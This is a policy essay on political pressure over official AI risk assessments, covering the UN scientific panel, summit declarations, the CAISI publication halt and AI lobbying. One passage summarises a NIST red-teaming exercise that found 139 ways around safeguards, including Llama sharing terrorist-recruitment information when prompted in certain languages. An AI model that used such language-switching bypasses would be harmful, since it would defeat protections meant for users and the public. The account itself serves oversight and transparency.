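In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the UN's own expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 experts, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The rules exclude UN employees but not employees of AI companies, though all candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

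Governments created the panel without a vote, but the United States demanded a vote on its members. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links with a state-owned bank. About 2,600 people had applied for the 40 places, the Inquirer reports, and the United States complained that the selection had not been transparent.

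#### A limit in the mandate

Governments restricted the panel to non-military matters before it had any members, although they do not approve its text. The restriction grew over successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The second draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. The third stated that the resolution "does not touch" the military use of AI. The fourth, from July 2025, limited the panel's own activities to non-military matters, as did the final resolution.

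The panel's first report therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technologies. The drafts don't show who wanted this limit. Governments may have had a legitimate reason for it, because they already discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks. The panel also tells readers about the gap and quotes the rule that caused it, so they have no reason to take the omission as a sign that the risks are small.

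#### The first report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its wording is fairly strong. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also describes benefits in medicine and science, and says the risk of AI-assisted pandemics remains poorly understood.

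The report also states plainly which countries dominate the technology, estimating that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Delegates negotiating such a sentence might try to remove it, given the dispute over income groups in Berlin.

The panel had full discretion over the content. Its members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and the UN staff who helped with the drafting answered to the panel on matters of substance. The result represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" at the launch, according to a United Nations transcript. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre rather than towards the most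 alarming claim.

This is close to the "least drama" argument, and such a floor could mislead readers. Suppose ten of the 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 2%, twenty at 10% and ten at 30%. All of them can agree that the chance is at least 2%, but their average estimate is 13%. A reader who should take precautions above 10% would wrongly decide not to if they treated the floor as the panel's best estimate. The panel could avoid this by publishing the spread of opinion, which would also show how many members thought the danger was small.

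*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the panel for smoothing over disagreement in this way. It points out that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, and that the panel has not explained how it settles them. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on procedures for settling disagreements and publish them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had left the matter open because they couldn't agree on detailed principles themselves.

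Tucker and colleagues also suspect a bias in the other direction. They think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems because of some prominent members' research interests. They may be right, but the choice of topics alone doesn't show whether they are, since impartial members might have chosen the same ones. Readers could judge better if the panel explained how it ranked its topics.

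Funding is another concern. The report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology industry, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Members had to declare their interests when they applied, but the report doesn't include those declarations. Without this information, outsiders can't rule out a conflict of interest, though Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture.

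### Four summit declarations

Declarations from AI summits have no scientific authors who could resist the delegates. Governments have negotiated a declaration at each of the four main summits since 2023, and the descriptions of the risks in these declarations have changed.

| Summit | How the text refers to risk or safety | The United States, Britain and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | All signed |
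| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | "severe risks" | China did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | The United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | All signed |

The phrases from Bletchley and Seoul describe what AI might do to people, while those from Paris and New Delhi describe the kind of AI that governments want. Someone who read only the later phrases could reasonably conclude that safety was one desirable quality among several, and would not learn that anyone feared a catastrophe.

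The summits' titles changed too, from the AI Safety Summit, which was the first, to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Part of the change in wording therefore probably reflects a change of subject. France wanted to promote its own AI companies, and India's technology minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report that linked safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power.

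A column in The Straits Times blames American pressure for pushing risk out of the main discussions in Paris. The United States was hostile to regulation, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry", as reported in Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. But an opinion column and a speech don't show that American negotiators removed a warning from the text.

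The US and Britain didn't sign the Paris declaration, despite its mild wording. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The British government later explained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. The US apparently stayed out because it disliked international rules on AI, and Britain partly because the text avoided hard questions. Stronger wording might therefore have won Britain's signature without losing that of the US, which hadn't signed anyway.

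Agreement between governments does not always produce bland wording. The United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments may accept frightening wording more easily when it has no consequences, and it probably helped that the declaration claimed only a "potential" for such harm and obliged nobody to act.

### Candour or ownership?

Bengio prefers to keep governments away from the scientific text. At the launch of the UN report, he said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, citing the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. The UN panel therefore reports the evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

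The separation protects candour, but it also makes the findings easier for governments to dismiss. No government has accepted the panel's sentence about catastrophic outcomes, so a minister can call it the opinion of 40 professors. If governments had approved it, even in a weaker form, a citizen could quote it back to them. How useful government approval is depends on the problem. A shared text was clearly useful for climate change, because countries had to negotiate over decades about who should cut emissions. But a warning that a new AI model can help attackers break into hospitals needs to reach the hospitals quickly, and whether every foreign ministry agrees with it matters much less.

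Some arrangements fall between the two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council that could add dissenting footnotes to the experts' report but would need a two-thirds majority for each amendment to the text. A single government could then record its objection without deleting the finding, and readers would see both. A large bloc could still force a cut, so publishing the experts' version as well would help.

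The General Assembly did not adopt that plan, but governments can still influence the UN panel. The panel depends on voluntary contributions, its members serve three-year terms, and the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session beginning in September 2027. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to censor themselves.

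## What happened to the US government's AI assessments from 2024 to 2026?

The pressure on the US government's AI assessments is mostly domestic, because the government doesn't have to negotiate their wording with other countries. Since late 2024, NIST has left one finished report unpublished, CAISI has lost two directors, and White House officials have reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. Some of these events are on the record, but the evidence about motives comes almost entirely from unnamed officials.

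### The report on 139 flaws

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. NIST ran the exercise with a company called Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the targets included Meta's language model Llama, an avatar generator from Synthesia and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Company representatives attended.

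The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They based their tests on a NIST document about the risks of generative AI and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful, so the report contained criticism of NIST, which would have to publish it.

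NIST never published the report. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a note on a Williams College website, where they mentioned that it was January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The note is good first-hand evidence that the report existed and was not published. Its only evidence of the motive is the date, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

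Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED in August 2025 that the aim was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion as a subject. But a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the problem may be older than the change of government. The Decoder, which relays these accounts, adds that NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

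If WIRED's sources are right, this was self-censorship of the kind that Leaver modelled. Trump did not take office until 20 January 2025, so officials would have been guessing what a future government might dislike, and nobody would have needed to give an order.

NIST also had a security reason to wait to publish, since a list of 139 working attacks could help criminals until the companies fixed their products. But it could have left out the instructions for each attack and still published the number of flaws, the languages in which Llama failed and the criticism of its own guidance.

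### An instruction to remove words

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for the kind of red-teaming described in the unpublished report. In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation", "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "climate change" from its risk framework. It is unclear whether NIST has done so.

Testers can use NIST's guidance as a checklist, as the participants in Arlington did, so a risk removed from the text may also be dropped from the tests. A supporter of the change could reply that "misinformation" is a political label, and that a framework can cover harmful falsehoods without it. But the same plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan therefore treats slanted output from Chinese models as an official concern, but leaves it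 unclear whether slanted output from American models is one too.

### A director for four days

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI in April 2026. He was out four days later, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Wall Street Journal's June article, carried by Hindustan Times, reported that the White House had asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Earlier that year, the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

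A political objection to Burns explains the sudden reversal better than a conflict of interest does, though the only sources for it are unnamed officials. A conflict of interest would have been a legitimate concern, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models alongside those of its rivals. But whoever appointed Burns presumably knew he had worked at Anthropic, and the government could have asked him to sell any shares, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain, and to stay out of decisions about the company.

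Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. In his letter, Khanna first says that Fall resigned, but then asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" him. The Associated Press also describes a resignation, so there is no good reason yet to call Fall's departure a dismissal. The director of NIST has since run CAISI alongside his main job, so the centre's staff probably have a weaker defender in any argument over publication.

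### Who told CAISI to stop publishing?

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. Access lasts up to 30 days, though an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, according to Gizmodo.

The order gave security officials the job of developing "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of advanced models (quoted in Budd, 2026, a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd). The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are responsible for this process, and they also decide which models are capable enough to count. The head of the NSA decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers.

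A week later the Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Its unnamed sources said one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on computer security. They described the order as a victory for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both wanted security to count for more in model testing. Some other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought a new group was getting work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the whole administration was working closely together, and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

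Many later accounts of the halt depend on this one article. Gizmodo and Budd's letter both cite the Journal for it, so neither independently confirms it. Huston's published statement didn't confirm or deny the instruction. The claim of a halt therefore remains in the third grade of evidence, even though dozens of people may have repeated it.

### What did the halt stop?

CAISI went on publishing. The table lists the evaluations of particular models that appear in the records of NIST and AISI.

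| Model | Developer's country | When the evaluation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude (Anthropic) | United States | Late 2024 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | United States | December 2024 |
| Three DeepSeek models | China | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China | July 2026, after the halt |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | July 2026, after the halt |
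| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China | August 2026 or later, after the halt |

The centre published three evaluations in the year before the reported halt and three more in the months after it, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The instruction may have lapsed quickly or applied only to American models. In the latter case, outsiders had no reason to expect the reports it stopped, because the institute had published no evaluation devoted to an American model since 2024.

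That gap is at least as important as the halt, and it began long before June 2026. CAISI's mandate covers both American and foreign systems, and it was testing both. But its published work after 2024 used American models mainly as a benchmark for foreign ones, and the American models usually came out ahead. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called that model the most capable from a Chinese company at its release. Six months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro became the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was still about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

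All of this may be accurate, but a comparison can't establish that the winner is safe. Suppose a Chinese model obeys malicious instructions in 48% of attacks and an American model in 4%. The Chinese model is 12 times worse, and that would make a good headline. A company whose American-made agent faces 1,000 such attacks would still lose control of it about 40 times. (The percentages are illustrative.)

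CAISI had innocent reasons to concentrate on China. It was following instructions in the Action Plan, and it could test China's open-weight models without the developers' cooperation. It needs that cooperation from American companies, which may insist on confidentiality. CAISI is also short of staff. IFP, a think tank that wants to strengthen the centre, describes government briefings on AI as infrequent and "sanitized" because too few experts are available to prepare them.

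These reasons make the pattern understandable, but they also mean that CAISI's silence about an American model is no reassurance.

One omission from the later reports is harder to explain by commercial interests. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The evaluations partly support his complaint. Censorship was among the headline findings on DeepSeek in 2025, whereas the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was meant to cover only capabilities, security and safeguards, according to NIST. American companies would presumably have welcomed more evidence of Chinese propaganda, so a shortage of staff or a wish to avoid offending China seems a more likely reason than pressure from those companies. Officials were also free to drop such findings because the Action Plan called for CAISI to publish them only "as appropriate".

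### Secret findings with public consequences

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The government allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. This account comes from a U.S. Senate letter (2026) signed by five Democrats.

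The government did not disclose the security concern behind the order. The concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards in limited circumstances. Nobody has published the finding, so outsiders can't tell whether that description is accurate. If it is, the order looks like an overreaction, and the warning behind it was probably inflated. The description may instead have understated a serious flaw.

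CAISI apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the article attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI.

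The government was also slow to disclose the rules for future tests. It finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Officials have a less obvious reason to withhold the procedure, such as who runs the tests and how a company can challenge the result, than to keep the test questions secret, which is reasonable.

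The framework was nominally voluntary, but the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, said in its newsletter that the government, given its earlier actions against Anthropic, might enforce it as if it were mandatory. Companies may also agree to almost any request if they fear an export ban. The framework initially exempted open-weight models, though WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include them once they reached the level of the best closed models.

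### Congress asks for reasons

Budd was the first of these members of Congress to object. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was necessary, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

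On 3 August, the five Democratic senators asked who evaluates models, what standard justifies a restriction, whether independent experts can take part and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials keep records when they informally tell a company to change a model. Such records are important for anyone who later investigates pressure, because a request made by phone leaves no written draft. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days.

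Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the departures of the two directors, the deletion of the May notice about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the reported block on publication. None of the three letters seems to have received a public answer. A department can ignore a letter from a minority member of a committee with few consequences, so the lack of an answer is weak evidence of anything beyond reluctance to reply.

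Members of both parties objected to the secrecy in these letters, but much of their argument was about competition with China. Budd and Khanna both emphasized Chinese models, and the senators worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Nobody in this correspondence asked specifically for CAISI's unpublished results on American models, although the public would probably learn more from those results than from another report on DeepSeek.

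### Closer to the White House

On 29 September, Trump ordered the use of the term "super intelligence", which changed CAISI's name to CAISSI. By the next day, NIST had changed the title of its web page about artificial intelligence, which it had run since 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

The new term matters for risk assessments because it is almost the same as "superintelligence", which researchers generally use for a hypothetical system that far outperforms humans. Some of the gravest warnings about AI concern such systems. If the government uses the new term for an ordinary chatbot, its experts will have to find another way to say that a future system might be different in kind. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the term to create this difficulty.

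In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

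If the Commerce Department did invite Cairncross to help manage the centre, he had some authority over it when he told it to halt in June. But a Commerce official has an obvious reason to claim that Lutnick agreed to an arrangement that reduced Lutnick's own power.

Some of the change had apparently happened by 8 November. Two former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. These sources appear to be different from The Information's, so this claim is somewhat better supported than the claim of a halt, though all the sources remain anonymous.

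Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which would be a real advantage for such a small office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The White House edited press releases about New York's air in 2001, which is a reason to take this fear seriously. The formal clearance process in that case produced emails and drafts that inspectors could read, but an informal arrangement might leave no such records.

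### Which explanation fits best?

Security concerns explain much of the government's secrecy about its test results. Models that can break into computer networks are dangerous, and the order of 2 June openly provides for classified tests. But CAISI and its British counterpart published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, so officials had no general objection to releasing such results. They may have thought American models needed more secrecy because anyone could soon test Kimi K3, whereas a detailed report on a closed American model might tell a foreign government something new. Even so, the government could publish a brief overall result and keep the details classified.

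The evidence of rivalry between offices is more specific. The order gave other agencies work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing, and a White House national security memo the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Rivalry would explain the deleted notice, the halt and the October move, all of which shifted control away from the Commerce Department. It doesn't explain why the offices that gained control wanted less published, since an office that takes over testing could just as easily publish more to advertise its new role.

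OpenAI's conduct counts against a simple version of the theory that the government silenced CAISI to please AI companies. In June, the company published a policy blueprint that asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the centre's testing to reporters. Unnamed sources told the Journal that OpenAI and other companies had also talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power. Companies that had got the government to silence CAISI would be unlikely to campaign for it.

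OpenAI's support may still have been self-interested. The company had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration and might reasonably have preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could delay a release. Lehane reportedly praised the centre's sophisticated tests and its relationships with companies. OpenAI could have wanted a stronger tester without wanting it to publish unfavourable results.

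The interests of investors and developers may also differ. Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, whoever ran it. That argument may have helped to shorten the access period from 90 days to 30, though nobody has produced evidence of a link. In June, however, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two products, which suggests that it was not merely deferring to industry. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 that month after discussions with officials.

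Hostility to Anthropic is consistent with the removal of Burns and may have made the June export order more severe. But it explains the halt poorly, because an administration that wanted to hurt Anthropic would have found it useful to have a public report on the dangers of the company's models.

Burns probably lost his job because of political hostility, while security concerns and a struggle for control probably led to the halt. The long absence of reports on American models began well before either event, so it needs a different explanation. The instruction to study China and CAISI's dependence on voluntary access are enough to explain it without any secret intervention by a company. For the same reasons, restoring CAISI to its position before June 2026 would not give the public regular assessments of American models.

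### A risk report from the president's advisers

The next official American assessment may come from outside the testing centre. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its three vice chairs head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office. The force has no statutory authority, so it can't compel a company to hand over a model or a document (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

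At its first meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from PCAST, the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology. According to a White House account that NDTV published, the report is to evaluate risks from cyber attacks, biological threats, "model control and accountability" and other concerns. The remit is fairly broad, since it includes the possibility that developers will lose control of their systems.

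The Force must also write its own report, separate from PCAST's. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that gives the Force 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. If the period began after the announcement in October, it would end in February 2027. The White House account gives no deadline for PCAST, but the council would presumably have to finish earlier for the Force to use its findings.

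Outside advisers like PCAST's members often keep their businesses and investments. Sacks joined the council after he stepped down as Trump's AI adviser. He is also an external participant in the Force, so he could influence both reports. His career has been in technology investment, and in June he warned against overzealous testing. He may be right, and sincere, but he has already taken a public position on one of the report's central questions.

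Even a small effect on share prices can create a large financial incentive. A hypothetical adviser with $100 million in AI shares would lose $2 million if a frank report lowered their price by 2%. By Stigler's reasoning, an adviser whose companies already met strict security standards might instead gain from an alarming report. Readers can't tell whether a member would gain or lose from such a report without knowing what that member owns.

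There is a good case for including investors and executives on PCAST. They know what safeguards cost, how companies make decisions and which proposals would be impossible to carry out, and a president who distrusts academic warnings may listen to them. But the International AI Safety Report obtained similar knowledge by asking companies to comment on a draft while independent writers kept control of the text. As members of PCAST, investors and executives would be responsible for the conclusions.

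Political pressure may matter more than anyone's investments. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and he announced the Force as a way to keep America ahead. An adviser who concludes that the danger is serious would have to tell him he was wrong. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and a Pentagon official to lead the Force treats AI safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, which could push consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

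In November 2026 the White House was still describing the PCAST report as something Trump had commissioned. No draft or findings were public, so it would be premature to accuse the council of softening anything. When the final version appears, readers will be able to compare it with the published remit and see whether it covers loss of control as fully as it covers foreign hackers. It will also matter whether PCAST had access to CAISI's unpublished tests of American models, because without them the council would have to depend heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

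## Who lobbies over AI risk, and does it change official texts?

Besides sitting on advisory councils, AI companies can influence what officials write about their products by paying lobbyists, spending money on elections, commenting on drafts, funding research and exchanging staff with the government. Most of this is legal, and officials often learn things from it that they couldn't learn elsewhere. It is much easier to find out how much companies spend than whether the spending changed a text.

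For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about the methods companies use to influence it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or directing officials' attention to some questions and away from others. Thirteen described ordinary advocacy such as lobbying, and ten described influence over academic research. The counts reflect what the experts had noticed and don't measure how often companies used each method or whether it worked. The study also predates the second Trump administration and most of the spending described below.

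Newer research, such as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), studies the public comments through which companies and others bring evidence to regulators. Each comment has a date and an author, so researchers can compare it with the rule that follows, which is rarely possible with a private meeting.

### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total covers every subject connected with AI, including data centres, and lobbying over official findings about risk is probably a small part of it.

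Spending has risen since then. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

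Some of this lobbying concerns the testing of AI models. Infobae reports that in the third quarter OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, about subjects including cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the spring, and AI safety standards were among the subjects the company lobbied on, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

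American disclosure forms list the subjects and the offices contacted, but not what the company asked for. OpenAI's forms therefore don't show whether it wanted more government testing, as its public support for CAISI would suggest, or limits on what the testers could do with their results.

The sums are also tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. If an official finding lowered that by 1%, its owners would lose $14 billion, roughly 9,000 times what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying in the quarter. A company that spends little on lobbying may therefore still care about a report, and doubling its spending doesn't necessarily double its influence.

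### Lobbying in Brussels

The 23 biggest tech lobbyists in Brussels, counting only those that declare at least €1 million each, declare combined spending of €73 million a year, up 58% since 2020, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports a wider count of €151 million for the tech industry. LobbyControl campaigns for tighter limits on lobbying, but the companies themselves supplied the numbers to a public register. The register isn't very reliable, since LobbyControl found at least 16 entries whose declared spending seemed implausibly high, and it suspects other lobbyists of declaring too little.

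Companies also get more of officials' time than their critics do. In 2025, European Commissioners' senior staff held 40% of their meetings with companies, 29% with business associations and 16% with non-governmental organizations (NGOs), down from 22% for NGOs under the previous Commission. These figures cover all industries. Officials have good reasons to talk to the businesses they regulate, but those who meet businesses four times as often as NGOs will probably know the businesses' arguments better.

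Attendance was even more uneven when the Commission was preparing its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to loosen several digital laws, including the AI Act. Companies accounted for 114 of the 138 participants at five workshops, and civil society organizations for nine. LobbyControl argues that the proposal closely mirrors the industry's demands. But a widely read report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had singled out the AI Act for deregulation in September 2024, so the Commission might have proposed something similar without the workshops. Meta complained afterwards that the proposal "falls significantly short".

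### Election money on both sides

Two networks with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Official filings covering the period up to 20 October gave lower figures. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (2026) cites a CNBC count of about $34 million for the Leading the Future network and about $39 million for groups favouring stronger safeguards.

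The donors on both sides have a stake in how governments regulate AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Public First Action, the fundraising arm of the other network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta has separately promised tens of millions of dollars for state elections, and an affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

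The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written a law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans and report major incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%.

Election spending can affect official assessments because Congress sets the testing centre's budget and legal powers. Each network spent more than five times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. A legislator considering compulsory tests has seen what happened to Bores and might decide to leave the subject alone, even without being lobbied. This would be the kind of self-censorship that Leaver found among electricity regulators, although the pressure there came from public complaints rather than campaign advertisements.

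The election results suggest that the threat has limits. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, was one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, yet he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good to society, which gives politicians a reason to risk displeasing the industry.

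According to these figures, advocates of stricter rules were already spending at least as much as their opponents when Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His complaint is a common one, and it was roughly true of AI election spending in late 2025.

### Research and staff

No comparable totals exist for research funding or for moves between company and government jobs, although both may affect assessments more directly than an election does. Testing institutes rely on outside studies, and if companies pay for many of these, they can influence which questions the literature answers. LobbyControl points to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank funded by large technology companies, which urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws". It also describes an open letter, organized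 by Meta, that claimed to represent European businesses. At least a third of the signatories worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it.

Expert staff are scarce, so governments often hire people from the companies they will assess. Collin Burns, who briefly headed CAISI, had come from Anthropic. Such people know which tests a company would find hardest to pass. They may also keep the company's view of what counts as a serious danger, which for a former Anthropic employee might well be more alarming than the government's. Officials also move to industry, as Philip Cooney did when he left the White House for ExxonMobil. Such a move can be a reward for past leniency or simply a better job, and its date rarely shows which.

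### Four versions of the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of lobbyists' influence than any spending figure, because its successive drafts are public. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code describes how. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen outside experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Commission's AI Office selected them partly for their independence and lack of financial interests, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They received 427 submissions before drafting began and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the process.

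The list of risks that companies had to assess changed as follows:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Companies must consider it |

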